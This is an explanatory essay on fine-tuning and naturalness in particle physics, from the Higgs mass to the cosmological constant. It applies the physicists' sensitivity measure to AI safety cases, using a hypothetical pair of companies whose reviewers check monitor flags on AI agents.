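# Safety arguments that depend on large effects cancelling, and the physicists' suspicion of fine-tuning

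## What is a fine-tuned theory, and what would a fine-tuned safety argument be?

A theory or argument is fine-tuned if its inputs must be set very precisely to get the stated result. Particle physicists use the term as a criticism. Since the late 1970s, many of them have held that a good theory should yield the observed values without such precise settings. They call this requirement naturalness, and they have built theories and planned experiments around it. In a typical fine-tuned theory, a small observed quantity is the difference between two enormous ones.

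Arguments about the safety of AI systems can take the same form. A developer may concede that a system poses a large danger, point to a large protection against it, and conclude that the system is safe because the protection slightly outweighs the danger. Whether the physicists' distrust should extend to such an argument depends on exactly what they object to. Most of them would give the mass of the Higgs boson as an example.

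### The Higgs boson's mass

The Higgs boson, a particle discovered at the Large Hadron Collider in 2012, has a mass of 125 GeV. (A GeV, or gigaelectronvolt, is a unit of energy that particle physicists also use for mass; a proton's mass is slightly less than 1 GeV.) In the Standard Model, the theory that covers the known particles and every force except gravity, the Higgs mass is the sum of two parts, and experimenters can measure only the total.

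One part is the bare mass, the number physicists write into the equations for the Higgs before accounting for its interactions with other particles. The other part is the quantum correction. In quantum theory, empty space is full of short-lived "virtual" particles, and interacting with them changes the Higgs boson's mass. Giudice (2008), in *Naturally Speaking*, compares this to putting a light particle at rest into a box of hot gas, where collisions soon bring its energy up to the typical energy of the gas. For the Higgs, the counterpart of the gas's temperature is the highest energy that the virtual particles can have. Physicists set this limit, called the cutoff, at the energy where they expect the Standard Model to stop being right and a fuller theory to take over.

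Nobody knows where that is. Rosaler and Harlander (2018), in *Naturalness, Wilsonian Renormalization, and "Fundamental Parameters" in Quantum Field Theory*, give a range from about 1,000 GeV, a lower limit set by the collider's measurements, to 10¹⁹ GeV. The upper figure is the Planck scale, where physicists can no longer ignore quantum effects in gravity. The correction grows with the square of the cutoff, so the sum is one of squared masses:

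observed mass² = bare mass² + quantum correction

The left-hand side is about 10⁴, in GeV squared. With the cutoff at the Planck scale, the correction is negative and of order 10³⁸. The bare term must then be positive and of the same order, and the two must cancel to about one part in 10³⁴. Giudice's figure is 10³², because he multiplies the correction by a factor of roughly a hundredth. He likens the precision to balancing a pencil as long as the solar system on a tip one millimetre wide. If the cutoff is only 1,000 GeV, each term shrinks to around 10⁶, and they must cancel to between one part in a hundred and one part in a thousand. Rosaler and Harlander say many physicists find even that problematic.

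The cutoff stands in for very heavy particles, which appear in almost every larger theory that physicists have imagined. The Higgs mass is sensitive to these particles whatever method of calculation is used. Dimopoulos (2026), in *The BSM Rollercoaster, 1980–2000*, recalls that around 1979 Steven Weinberg, one of the architects of the Standard Model, sent a few friends a preprint arguing that a different method removes the fine-tuning problem, then withdrew it and asked them to tear up their copies. That method hides the large terms but does not remove the sensitivity to heavy particles. Some physicists and philosophers, including Rosaler and Harlander, still suspect that the cancellation is an artefact of how one chooses to write the theory down, since nobody could measure the bare mass even in principle.

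### Why the electron is no puzzle

The electron is about 250,000 times lighter than the Higgs boson, but its mass does not cause the same alarm. It once would have, because Hendrik Lorentz pictured the electron as a small ball of charge. The electric field around such a ball holds energy, which adds to the electron's mass, and the smaller the ball, the greater this energy. Experiments have since shown that the electron, if it has a size at all, is smaller than 10⁻¹⁷ cm. *Naturalness Under Stress* (Dine, 2015) calculates that, on Lorentz's picture, the field energy of an electron this small would be tens of thousands of times the observed mass, so a bare mass of the opposite sign would have to cancel nearly all of it.

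In 1934 Victor Weisskopf redid the calculation with relativistic quantum mechanics, which includes the positron, the electron's antiparticle. His first attempt still contained the dangerous term, but it dropped out when he corrected a mistake following a remark by Wendell Furry. The remaining contribution grows only with the logarithm of the cutoff, and changes the mass by only about 20 per cent even for an electron 10⁻³¹ cm across.

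The reason is chiral symmetry. If the electron's mass were exactly zero, the equations would keep their form under a transformation that acts differently on left-handed and right-handed electrons. Quantum corrections cannot break this symmetry, so a mass of zero stays zero. Corrections to a small mass are therefore proportional to the mass itself, and it stays small whatever happens at very short distances, without any large terms having to cancel.

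Gerard 't Hooft turned this into a general condition in his lectures *Naturalness, Chiral Symmetry, and Spontaneous Chiral Symmetry Breaking* ('t Hooft 1980). A parameter may be small if setting it to zero gives the theory more symmetry. Physicists call such a parameter technically natural. The electron's mass qualifies, but the Higgs mass does not, because setting it to zero in the Standard Model adds no symmetry. The correction to the Higgs mass therefore need not shrink with the mass itself. Supersymmetry, a proposed extension of the Standard Model, appealed to physicists largely because it could protect the Higgs mass. As Dimopoulos explains, it pairs the Higgs with a partner particle of the electron's general type and ties their masses together, so whatever protects the partner's mass from large corrections also protects the Higgs mass.

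As Dine and Giudice state 't Hooft's condition, a quantity should be small *only* if a symmetry protects it. Profumo (2026), in *What Naturalness Measures*, reads the condition more modestly, as a guarantee that small numbers protected by a symmetry are stable, which implies nothing about unprotected ones. On this reading, a theory without the symmetry has no such guarantee, but it is not refuted by lacking one.

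A related idea is the autonomy of scales, the expectation that large-scale physics does not depend on the details of physics at much smaller distances. For example, an engineer can calculate the flow of water through a pipe without knowing anything about atomic nuclei. The Higgs mass violates this expectation, because it lies seventeen orders of magnitude below the Planck scale, yet a tiny change in the parameters at that scale would shift it.

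### Putting a number on tuning

Riccardo Barbieri and Giudice proposed the usual measure in 1988. Take a result O that depends on an input x. The sensitivity of O to x is

Δ = |d ln O / d ln x|

The logarithms turn both changes into proportions, so Δ is the percentage change in the result per one per cent change in the input. The volume of a cube has a sensitivity of 3 to the length of a side, because lengthening the side by 1 per cent increases the volume by about 3 per cent. At a sensitivity of 1, an error in the input produces an error of the same relative size in the result. At 100, a 1 per cent change in the input changes the result by 100 per cent, which doubles it or reduces it to zero. Giudice describes a sensitivity of 10 as a tuning of 10 per cent, and a sensitivity of 100 as a tuning of 1 per cent. If a theory has several inputs, the convention is to quote the largest sensitivity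 among them. The sensitivity of the Higgs's squared mass to its bare term is about 10³⁴ when the cutoff is at the Planck scale.

Such figures come from subtraction. If z = x − y, the sensitivity of z to x is x/|z|. So if x and y are each about 100 times as large as their difference, the sensitivity is about 100, whatever x and y represent. Wells (2018) argues in *Finetuned Cancellations and Improbable Theories* that this simple subtraction captures most of what physicists call fine-tuning. He adds the sensitivities to x and y, which gives (x + y)/|x − y|, and counts a total above 100 or 1,000 as large.

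The formula does not determine how much fine-tuning is too much. In the CERN Courier interview *Understanding naturalness* (2019), the theorist Nathaniel Craig called that a matter of personal judgement and said that the amount physicists find acceptable has changed over time. The formula's result also depends on which quantities one treats as inputs, and Profumo notes that a different choice can change it by more than a factor of ten.

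### Safety cases and margins

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the formal introduction of safety cases to the British nuclear industry in 1965. Carmakers, hospitals and high-rise building regulators have since adopted them, and AI developers have shown considerable interest since 2024. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) says that structured safety documentation should be required before any frontier reinforcement learning (training by reward) run proceeds. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that it is hard to make them as rigorous for AI models as for aviation or nuclear power.

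The stated use is part of the claim. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) uses the phrase "acceptably safe for a given context of operation". A safety case for a model that answers customers' questions would therefore not cover the same model running a laboratory's computers.

Most safety cases consist of claims, arguments and evidence, often set out as a diagram, and contain little arithmetic. Many of them nevertheless come down to a comparison between what could go wrong and what stands in its way. In its simplest quantitative form the comparison is

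margin = protection − threat

with both terms in the same units. The safety conclusion holds while the margin is positive.

Two hypothetical companies let AI agents write software on their internal machines. An automatic monitor flags suspicious actions, and each company claims in its safety case that a person looks at every flagged action the same day. Protection is the number of flags the staff can check in a day, and threat is the number the agents' actions set off.

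| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Protection (checks per day) | 1,200 | 100,000 |
| Threat (flags per day) | 200 | 99,000 |
| Margin | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Sensitivity of the margin to protection | 1.2 | 100 |
| Sensitivity of the margin to threat | 0.2 | 99 |
| Margin if true protection is 1 per cent lower | 988 | 0 |

The two margins are equal, so a summary that gave only the margin would rank the companies as equally safe. But Company A's staff would still get through the day's flags if they were five times slower than the managers believe, while Company B's safety argument fails if it overestimates how fast people read by even 1 per cent. Company B's argument is fine-tuned in the physicists' sense because it depends on a small difference between two large terms, and nothing in the argument ensures that the two terms change together.

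Feakins and colleagues argue that too many current AI safety cases rely on tests of the finished product to infer that a system is safe. An aircraft is safe to fly because of decisions engineers made throughout its development, and test flights without a crash are only one part of the case. Merely measuring a margin leaves a similar gap, because the measurement gives the margin's size on one day without explaining what would keep it positive on another. Chiral symmetry provides that kind of explanation for the electron, whose mass it keeps small.

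A difference from physics also counts against Company B. A physicist's theory has to reproduce a Higgs mass of 125 GeV, whereas a safety case needs only a positive margin, and a bigger one is always welcome. Company B could widen its margin by hiring more reviewers or running fewer agents. When a safety argument depends on a narrow difference, somebody has usually decided to accept that or has found no affordable way to widen it.

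### Improbable or fragile

The term "fine-tuned" conflates two complaints, and Rosaler and Harlander quote an early statement of each. In 1979, Leonard Susskind wanted a theory's experimental predictions to stay "stable against minute variations" of its basic inputs. A year later, 't Hooft questioned how the numbers came to match at all, because he thought it unlikely that a theory's free parameters had been "carefully adjusted by Nature to give cancelling effects".

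The Higgs raises both worries at once, which is probably why "fine-tuning" has been used for both. With the rounded figures above, changing the bare term by one part in a billion would shift the squared mass by 10²⁹, or 10²⁵ times its observed value. Only a very narrow range of bare terms gives the observed mass, so the result is unstable and also looks like extraordinary luck, though these two complaints have different grounds.

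Calling a match improbable requires an assumption about where the numbers come from. Wells assumes that x and y are independent and that each is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The chance that their combined sensitivity, (x + y)/|x − y|, is at least F is then 2/(F + 1). Company B's figures give F = 199, so the chance is 1 in 100. For the Higgs it is around 1 in 10³⁴. Wells cautions that any single pair of values is as likely as any other, so it is a mistake to draw a tiny box around a point after it has landed and then be surprised by the hit. The calculation is legitimate only because the definition of tuning marks out the narrow band of near-matches in advance.

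Not every near-match needs a theory to explain it. The Sun and the Moon look almost the same size from the Earth, and nobody searches for a law behind this coincidence, whose odds physicists have put at 1 in 50, according to *Fine-tuning versus naturalness*, an article in the particle-physics magazine Symmetry. The odds also change completely if x and y are not independent, because near-matches are common when something makes them rise and fall together. Company B's numbers are surely related in this way, since a company with more flags to check hires more people to check them.

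The subtraction alone makes the argument fragile, whether the original match was luck or policy. If Company B has overstated its reviewers' capacity by slightly more than 1 per cent, some flags go unread.

Either fault can occur without the other. A pencil standing on its tip is fragile, but if someone has just balanced it there, its position is no coincidence. Profumo gives an example of the reverse. The axion is a hypothetical particle that might make up dark matter, the unseen material that accounts for most of the matter in the universe. In one account of the axion's origin, the amount left today varies roughly as the square of an angle that the early universe happened to start with. The sensitivity is therefore about 2, so a small error in the angle would hardly change the result. But the theory still depends on luck if the universe was very unlikely to start with the required angle.

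The two complaints also call for different answers. A good explanation of why the terms agree is enough for someone who finds the match suspicious. Someone who finds the conclusion fragile will want a wider gap, better measurements, or a reason to think that the terms will go on agreeing when one of them moves. Company B's managers might explain that they hired reviewers until the staff could just cover last quarter's flags. That explains the match, but if the agents set off 2 per cent more flags next quarter, about a thousand a day will still go unread.

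## Has distrust of fine-tuning been a good guide in physics?

Defenders of naturalness usually argue from experience. Craig (2022), in *Naturalness*, calls it an "empirically-validated strategy for discovering new physics". The strategy is to look for an unknown particle or force whenever a quantity seems to need a delicate cancellation that the new particle or force would make unnecessary. The argument rests mainly on three cases: the masses of the electron, the pions and the charm quark. In each case, it matters whether physicists used naturalness to make a prediction or only noticed later that it fit the facts, because it is easy to find a rule that fits known facts.

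### The electron, the pions and the charm quark

Physicists applied this reasoning to the electron only in hindsight. Weisskopf's 1934 calculation depended on the positron, whose track Carl Anderson had photographed two years earlier. Paul Dirac had arrived at the particle by reconciling quantum mechanics with relativity, without worrying about cancellations. Giudice calculates that the energy of the electron's field would exceed its entire mass if the electron were smaller than about 3 × 10⁻¹⁵ metres. A physicist in 1900 who believed in naturalness could in principle have predicted that new physics would appear before experiments reached that distance. It did, but nobody made the prediction.

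Pions are light particles that consist of a quark and an antiquark, and they come in charged and neutral versions. The charged pion is slightly heavier because its electric field holds energy. Unlike the electron, it has no spin, and Weisskopf found in 1939 that nothing removes the dangerous term for a charged particle without spin. He suggested that a theory of such particles must involve "new features" at an energy set by the particle's own mass. For a pointlike pion, the field's contribution is

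m²(charged) − m²(neutral) = (3α/4π) Λ²

where α, about 1/137, is the strength of electromagnetism and Λ is the cutoff. The measured difference is (35.5 MeV)², an MeV being a thousandth of a GeV, so the cutoff comes out at about 850 MeV. The rho meson, a heavier relative of the pion, has a mass of 775 MeV. Around that energy the pion's inner structure begins to matter and the contribution stops growing. The agreement is striking, but physicists had known about the rho since 1961, and Craig classes both the pion and the electron as "post-dictions". Nor is 850 MeV a demanding limit, because strongly interacting particles are common in that range.

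The charm quark is the only case in which the reasoning came before the experimental discovery. The neutral kaon, another particle made of a quark and an antiquark, exists in two forms whose masses differ by 7 parts in 10¹⁵. In a theory with only the three quarks known in 1970, the calculated difference grows with the square of the cutoff and exceeds the measured difference once the cutoff passes 2 or 3 GeV. That year Sheldon Glashow, John Iliopoulos and Luciano Maiani showed that a fourth quark, charm, would add a second contribution of the opposite sign. The article *Glashow-Iliopoulos-Maiani mechanism* explains that the two contributions would cancel completely if charm were as heavy as the up quark. Charm is heavier, so a remainder is left that depends on its mass. In 1974 Mary Gaillard and Benjamin Lee used the kaon measurements to estimate a charm mass of about 1.5 GeV. That November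 experimenters discovered a particle made of a charm quark and its antiquark, and the charm quark's mass turned out to be about 1.2 GeV.

This success was real but limited, because Gaillard and Lee used naturalness only to estimate the charm quark's mass. James Bjorken and Glashow had already suggested a fourth quark in 1964, because it made the quarks resemble the electron and its relatives, and the 1970 proposal used it to explain why certain kaon decays are so rare. *Kaon and Charm Physics* also warns that the accuracy of the mass estimate "cannot be taken too seriously". Craig told CERN Courier that physicists had used the same arguments to predict, wrongly, a "wildly different value" for the weak scale, the energy at which the Higgs field gives other particles their masses.

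In all three cases physicists can identify the protecting mechanism: a symmetry for the electron, inner structure for the pion, and a matching quark for the kaon. Profumo therefore argues that the record supports technical naturalness, which concerns symmetry and sensitivity, but gives no support to the stronger claim that a theory with a large tuning number is implausible.

### The missing partners of the Higgs boson

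In 1970 Kenneth Wilson, who shaped the modern understanding of cutoffs, applied this reasoning to elementary particles without spin. Since no symmetry protects their masses, he thought it unlikely that any existed at energies experimenters could reach. Giudice reports that Wilson took the claim back in 2004 and called it a "blunder". In 2012 the LHC experiments discovered the Higgs boson, which is such a particle. By then most theorists had drawn a different conclusion from the same argument, that if the Higgs boson existed, other new particles must exist near its mass to protect that mass.

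Dimopoulos, who helped to build the leading theory of this kind, describes two waves of confidence. The first began in 1978 with technicolor, a theory in which new strongly interacting particles take the place of an elementary Higgs. It grew in 1981, when he and others worked out a realistic supersymmetric version of the Standard Model. But experimenters found no superpartners, the new particles that supersymmetry requires. They also didn't see the proton decay that theories unifying the forces had led them to expect. The annual meetings on those theories ended in 1989 with one titled *The Last Workshop on Grand Unification*.

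Two years later, precision measurements at the LEP and SLC colliders started the second wave. Theorists extrapolated the strengths of three forces to energies about fourteen orders of magnitude higher. The strengths met to within a few per cent if the calculation included superpartners near the weak scale, but clearly missed if it did not. Dimopoulos recalls a strong temptation to treat this as confirmation, and says that "many of us yielded". In his account, confidence was highest when theory and experiment seemed to be converging, and faded when the particles failed to appear.

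By then, theorists who would accept a tuning no worse than 10 per cent had concluded from naturalness that superpartners had to appear at LEP2, the collider's higher-energy run in the late 1990s, but none did. By 2008, according to Giudice, supersymmetric models survived only with a tuning of a few per cent. He expected the LHC to find new particles below about 1 TeV (1,000 GeV) and wrote that if it found nothing new linked to that scale, the naturalness criterion "would fail". Peskin (2025), in *What is the Hierarchy Problem?*, remembers similar expectations, with looser limits of 1 to 3 TeV for partners outside supersymmetry. Many theorists now say they never predicted discoveries at the LHC, but Peskin does not, and thinks physicists "ought to own the reasoning".

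The collider's two general-purpose experiments, ATLAS and CMS, have found no partners of any kind. They report the mass up to which they can exclude each type:

- **Gluinos**, the superpartners of the particles that carry the strong force: ATLAS excludes them up to 2.44 TeV, as *Top-Quark Physics after Evidence for Toponium* (2026) reports, and CMS up to 2.35 TeV, according to the review *Supersymmetry searches in CMS Run 2* (2025).
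- **Top squarks**, the superpartners of the top quark: the same review gives a CMS limit of 1.45 TeV. An ATLAS analysis that includes collisions from 2022 and 2023, *Search for direct pair production of top squarks* (2026), reaches about 1.06 TeV using only events with two charged leptons.
- **Charginos**, mixtures of the charged superpartners of the Higgs and W bosons: the CMS Collaboration (2026), in *Search for supersymmetric particle pair production*, excludes them up to 1.12 TeV.

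These are best cases, and each assumes that the particle decays in a particular way. The CMS search for charginos also covered top squarks just 80 to 173 GeV heavier than the particle they decay into, but excluded them only up to masses of 500–540 GeV.

The limits imply some fine-tuning because supersymmetry removes the large corrections to the Higgs mass completely only if superpartners are as light as the known particles. Heavier ones leave a remainder that grows roughly with the square of their mass. The top squark usually matters most, since the top quark interacts most strongly with the Higgs. Agashe, Giudice and colleagues (2026), in *The Super-Composite Higgs*, give its contribution as

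δm_h² ≈ (3y²/2π²) m² ln(M/m)

Here m is the top squark's mass and y, slightly below 1, is the strength of the top quark's interaction with the Higgs. M is the mediation scale, the energy at which supersymmetry breaking is passed on to the superpartners. The tuning is the observed squared Higgs mass divided by this contribution.

| Top squark mass | Tuning if M = 10¹⁶ GeV | Tuning if M = 10⁵ GeV |
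|---|---|---|
| 1.2 TeV | 0.3% | 2% |
| 2 TeV | 0.1% | 0.7% |
| 5 TeV | 0.02% | 0.2% |

The first row uses the experimental limit that Agashe and colleagues adopt, and the other two rows follow from their formula. The LHC's planned high-luminosity upgrade could exclude top squarks up to about 2 TeV. A mass of 5 TeV is relevant because, according to *Rare and Experimentally Challenging Supersymmetry Signatures* (2026), the simplest supersymmetric model yields a Higgs mass of 125 GeV only if the top squarks are heavier than about 5 TeV, or heavier than about 1 TeV and strongly mixed with each other.

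Other measures and models imply less fine-tuning. *The LHC has ruled out Supersymmetry* (2025) describes a measure on which only the higgsinos, the superpartners of the Higgs, must be light. Their mass must stay below roughly 200 to 400 GeV, and higgsinos this light tend to escape detection at the LHC. *The Landscape of Composite Higgs Models* (2026) cites studies that put the tuning at about 10 per cent even for top partners with masses of 2 to 5 TeV. For theories where the Higgs is made of smaller constituents, *pNGB Higgs Naturalness at a Tipping Point* (2025) projects a tuning of about 5 per cent by the end of the upgraded LHC's run if nothing new is found. Theorists have also designed partners that are not subject to the strong force. The *Physics Briefing Book* (2025), prepared to help Europe plan future colliders, notes that direct searches constrain these less. The same null results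 are therefore compatible with a tuning of one part in ten or one part in several hundred, depending on the model and the measure.

Agashe and colleagues concede that the known solutions with new particles near the weak scale need tunings "generally worse than one percent", but say that this is "not yet a definitive crisis", because supersymmetry could still explain most of the gap between the Higgs mass and the Planck scale. That defence is fair, since a tuning of one part in 300 is far milder than the one part in 10³⁴ that the Standard Model needs. Still, theorists have come to tolerate more severe tuning, from 10 per cent before LEP2 to a few per cent before the LHC and less than 1 per cent in many models now. If they relax the standard each time a prediction fails, experiments can hardly refute the rule against fine-tuning.

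### The cosmological constant

The worst case for naturalness is the cosmological constant, the energy density of empty space that makes the expansion of the universe accelerate. The problem involves no undiscovered particle. Every quantum field contributes to the constant, and with the cutoff at the Planck scale, the estimated contributions exceed the observed value by about 120 orders of magnitude, so something must cancel them to about one part in 10¹²⁰. Profumo notes that even a cutoff near the weak scale leaves a mismatch of 60 orders of magnitude.

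*The Higgs boson, naturalness, and the Universe* (Shaposhnikov, 2026) rejects the usual naturalness argument for the Higgs. It points out that the same logic, applied to the cosmological constant, predicts new physics at about 10⁻³ electronvolts, roughly a thousandth of the energy of a particle of visible light. Physicists have explored that range thoroughly, and their existing theories work well there. Exact supersymmetry would make the constant zero, but nature is plainly not supersymmetric at such low energies. Dimopoulos writes that nobody has found a generally accepted mechanism for the cancellation.

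Profumo does not think the failure carries over directly to the Higgs. The energy of empty space has observable effects only through gravity, and physicists have no reliable theory of gravity near the Planck scale. So they never had firm grounds for expecting autonomy of scales in this case, but he thinks the expectation was reasonable for the Higgs.

In 1987 Steven Weinberg proposed an explanation that needs no cancelling mechanism. If there are a great many universes, each with its own cosmological constant, observers can exist only in those where it is small, however rare those universes are. Where the constant is large and positive, expansion accelerates before gravity can pull matter together, so there are no galaxies, and therefore no stars, heavy elements or observers. Giudice illustrates this kind of selection with Mount Athos, a Greek peninsula of monasteries. A visitor there is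 far more likely to meet an Orthodox monk than a Chinese person, although Chinese people are a million times more common on Earth.

In the 1930s Dirac noticed that several enormous ratios in physics, one of which involved the age of the universe, were all close to 10⁴⁰. He concluded that gravity must weaken over time. But if gravity had been stronger in the past, the young Sun would have been bright enough to boil the Earth's oceans. In 1961 Robert Dicke explained the coincidence more simply. Observers appear only after stars have made heavy elements and before the stars burn out, so they are bound to find the universe at roughly the age that produces Dirac's coincidence.

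Dimopoulos visited Weinberg in October 1987 and left thinking that "the great man had lost his marbles". He changed his mind after 1998, when astronomers studying distant exploding stars discovered that the universe's expansion is accelerating. The constant they inferred was well below Weinberg's original upper limit, but it fell in a range to which Hugo Martel, Paul Shapiro and Weinberg had assigned considerable probability in a calculation finished shortly before the discovery. String theorists also found that their equations have a vast number of solutions, each describing a possible universe, which gave Weinberg's assumption some independent support.

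Physicists who accept this reasoning no longer need a hidden mechanism to explain a finely tuned value. In 2004 Dimopoulos and Nima Arkani-Hamed applied it to the Higgs mass in a theory now called Split Supersymmetry. They accepted a finely tuned Higgs mass and assumed that the only light superpartners are those that make the forces' strengths meet. Dimopoulos now considers this the most likely explanation of how nature works. He grants that the 1998 result did not prove that other universes exist, and that the argument depends on which quantities vary among them and how common each value is.

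### What so few cases can show

Defenders and critics mostly agree about these events but weigh them differently. Craig argues that people overrate the failures because unsolved problems attract attention, while the many quantities that satisfy naturalness go unnoticed. He told CERN Courier that the LHC's results count only against particular models, just as failed searches for dark-matter particles have not refuted dark matter. Peskin puts less weight on tuning numbers. He objects that the Standard Model does not explain why the Higgs field behaves as it does, which would need explaining even if no large effects had to cancel.

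On the other side, Profumo reports the physicist Sabine Hossenfelder's view that naturalness has seldom proved useful and that trying to solve its problems is "a waste of time". She argues in part that nobody can supply the probabilities needed to call a tuned value unlikely. *The life cycle of scientific principles* (2025) calls the status of naturalness in particle physics "strongly contested", and notes that physicists made it a principle only around 1980, after the charm prediction that its defenders now cite.

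Both sides count successes and failures in ways that make the record hard to use. Craig counts the proton's mass, one of the small numbers that had puzzled Dirac, as a triumph for natural reasoning. Dirac's own explanation was wrong, but physicists later found that the strong force produces the small mass without fine-tuning. Craig concludes that a wrong answer does not discredit the question. That is reasonable, but it means that the rule succeeds whenever someone finds an explanation and never clearly fails while one might still be found. Critics can overcount failures by treating every LHC search that finds nothing as a new one, when most of these searches test the same expectation. The successes overlap too, because the quarks and the electron's heavier relatives have stable masses for the same reason as the electron and should be counted with it as one case.

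The cases were also not chosen at random. Physicists retell the charm story because the prediction succeeded, and no one in 1970 listed every quantity to which the rule applied so that all could be checked later. Even a random sample of this size would give only a rough estimate of how often the rule is right. Suppose the electron, the pions and charm count as successes, and the Higgs's partners and the cosmological constant as failures. Three successes in five independent trials are compatible, at the 95 per cent confidence level, with a rule that is right anywhere from 15 to 95 per cent of the time. If we count only predictions made in advance, there is one success (charm) and two failures (LEP2 and the LHC), and the range widens to between 1 and 91 per cent. Even this calculation overstates the evidence, because both failures concern the same missing partners and so are not independent.

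Physics therefore gives safety reviewers no reliable estimate of how often conclusions that rest on cancellation turn out to be false. On the usual account, the Standard Model is the most famous fine-tuned theory in particle physics, yet Shaposhnikov notes that the only experimental results to contradict it so far show that neutrinos change from one type to another, which they could not do if they had no mass.

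## What justifies the distrust, and does the justification apply outside physics?

The record in physics is too short to show whether near-cancellations deserve distrust, so the case depends on the reasons physicists give. Some argue from probability that unrelated terms are unlikely to match so closely. Others follow the philosopher Porter Williams, who argues that a near-cancellation violates the autonomy of scales. Many simply calculate the sensitivity and treat a high value as a fault. The argument from probability carries over best to safety cases, but there it has to be about errors in people's estimates rather than how the true values came to match.

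### How a tuned theory loses a comparison

The exact form of the probability argument comes from Bayesian model comparison, a method for deciding between theories that contain unknown numbers. Before looking at the data, one gives each unknown number a prior, a probability distribution over its possible values. Each theory then assigns some probability to the observed result, averaged over the prior. The ratio of these two averages is the Bayes factor, and

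odds after the data = Bayes factor × odds before the data

A theory that produces the observed result only at a few special parameter settings has a low average likelihood, because most of the prior probability lies on settings that would produce a different result.

Suppose a measured quantity z lies between 9 and 11. In one theory z = x, and in the other z = 1,000 − x, where x is an unknown number between 1 and 1,000. Someone who does not know even the order of magnitude of x might assign equal probability to any ranges whose ends have the same ratio, such as 1 to 10, 10 to 100 and 100 to 1,000. The direct theory then gives the observed result a probability of 2.9 per cent. The subtracting theory requires x to be between 989 and 991, which has a probability of 0.029 per cent. The result is therefore about 99 times as probable under the direct theory, which is also the sensitivity of the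 subtracting theory's result to x (990 divided by 10).

*It's all in your head* (Fowlie, 2026) does this calculation for the Higgs problem, using the Z boson's mass, about 100 GeV, to represent the weak scale. In one model, the squared mass is an unknown parameter. In the other, it is the square of the Planck scale, which Fowlie puts at 10¹⁸ GeV, minus an unknown parameter. With the same prior for both parameters, the measured mass favours the first model by a factor of about 10³².

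This penalty does not come from a taste for simple theories. Fowlie shows the same effect with a falling ball. One law makes the distance fallen depend on time and time squared, and a rival law adds a term in time cubed. The rival can fit any data the first law fits, but it spreads its predictions over many more possible distances, so four measurements favour the simpler law by a factor of about 120. *Quantified naturalness from Bayesian statistics* (2012) had already proposed this kind of comparison as a foundation for the usual sensitivity measures, which it called "a bit ad-hoc".

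The size of the penalty depends on the prior. If background knowledge had confined the ball's cubic term to very small values, the four measurements would not have favoured either law. In the example with z, if equal intervals of x are considered equally likely instead, both theories give the observed result a probability of 0.2 per cent. The penalty then disappears, but only because the direct theory now does badly too: under either theory, one would expect a z in the hundreds. Fowlie finds the same with the Z boson. To rescue the tuned model alone, one would need a prior concentrated near the exact value that the cancellation requires, or a reason to let the parameter range over 10³² times as many orders of magnitude in the untuned model.

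### Nobody knows the distribution

Hossenfelder (2018), in *Screams for Explanation*, objects that the argument needs a probability distribution over possible values and that physicists do not have one. They usually assume, often without stating it, that a parameter without units is about equally likely to fall anywhere between −1 and 1. Typical values are then of order 1 and tiny differences between parameters are rare, but only because of the assumed width: "We get out what we put in," Hossenfelder writes. If the distribution were only 10⁻¹⁴ wide, two parameters would typically differ by about 10⁻¹⁴, and near-cancellations would be common. Replying that so narrow a distribution is itself fine-tuned requires a probability distribution over distributions, then another over those, and so on. Observation cannot settle which distribution is right, because there is only one set of laws of nature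 to observe.

Hossenfelder's historical example is the dispute over whether the Earth goes round the Sun. If it does, nearby stars should appear to shift during the year, but early astronomers saw no shift. For the theory to be right, the stars had to be enormously far away, which its critics thought unnatural. They had assumed, with no data on stars, that the stars should be about as far from the planets as the planets are from each other.

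Wells (2025), in *The Intrinsic and Extrinsic Hierarchy Problems*, accepts part of this objection. On his account, naturalness is a valid tool only if some process drew the parameters from a distribution and nothing steered the draw towards a particular outcome. Any kind of process would do, such as quantum events at the birth of the universe. If the parameters simply are what they are, no value is improbable and the Higgs mass poses no problem. A related paper, *Naturalness, Extra-Empirical Theory Assessments, and the Implications of Skepticism* (2018), also requires the distribution to be stated, because without one, talk of naturalness "has little to do with theory plausibility".

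If the values were drawn at random, Wells thinks physicists can use the argument without knowing the exact distribution. Tighter tuning is still less probable, and the result hardly depends on the limits chosen for the range. He compares this with counting the stars in two galaxies of similar size. Nobody knows the exact distribution of such counts, but everyone would be surprised if the totals differed by only a handful of stars. The reasoning fails if the distribution has a sharp peak in the wrong place. In the earlier paper on cancellations, Wells mentioned two possible causes of such a peak: equations that drive many starting values towards the same end point, and the statistics of a large collection of possible universes.

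Fowlie thinks that both critics misunderstand the prior probabilities, which describe what a physicist knows about a parameter and are not part of the theory. Nothing random determines the 10,000th binary digit of pi, yet someone who has not calculated it can reasonably give 0 and 1 a probability of one half each. A physicist who does not know a parameter's value can likewise assign probabilities to its possible values.

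Hossenfelder also objects that these comparisons unfairly favor supersymmetry, because they do not count the symmetry itself as an extra assumption. Fowlie agrees that a penalty for this assumption belongs in the odds assigned before seeing the data. A critic who initially thought theories without large corrections were 10³² times less plausible would end up at even odds, but the measurement would still have changed the odds by a factor of 10³².

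Fowlie's reply shows that the argument doesn't need a random draw, but it leaves open which prior to use. The choice hardly matters for a tuning of one part in 10³², because any broad prior gives the tuned theory a negligible chance of producing the observed value, but it matters a good deal for a tuning of one part in 100. In the example with z, two ordinary priors gave the subtracting theory probabilities that differed by a factor of seven, and one of them removed the penalty. Wells now calls a tuning high at one part in 10,000 and extreme at one part in a million. Company B's safety argument has a sensitivity of 100, well below both thresholds, so a reviewer who calls its narrow margin improbable needs better grounds for the prior than a physicist does.

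One defence of naturalness does not rely on probabilities. According to *Assumptions for Naturalness*, a post by a physicist on the blog 4gravitons, many theorists assume that the final theory of physics will have no adjustable numbers. That theory would then have to determine the Higgs mass, and nobody knows of one that gives the observed mass without also predicting new particles within the LHC's reach. The post concedes that this is partly an argument from ignorance. The defence has no obvious counterpart for safety cases, because nobody expects a final theory to determine the quantities they depend on, such as the number of reviewers a company employs.

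### Whether small details can be ignored

Williams's argument does not need a prior either. As Profumo describes it, the problem with the Higgs mass is that it depends on what happens at far shorter distances. Physicists have good reason to expect otherwise, because very heavy particles usually have little effect on processes at much lower energies. They call this decoupling and have proved it for many theories.

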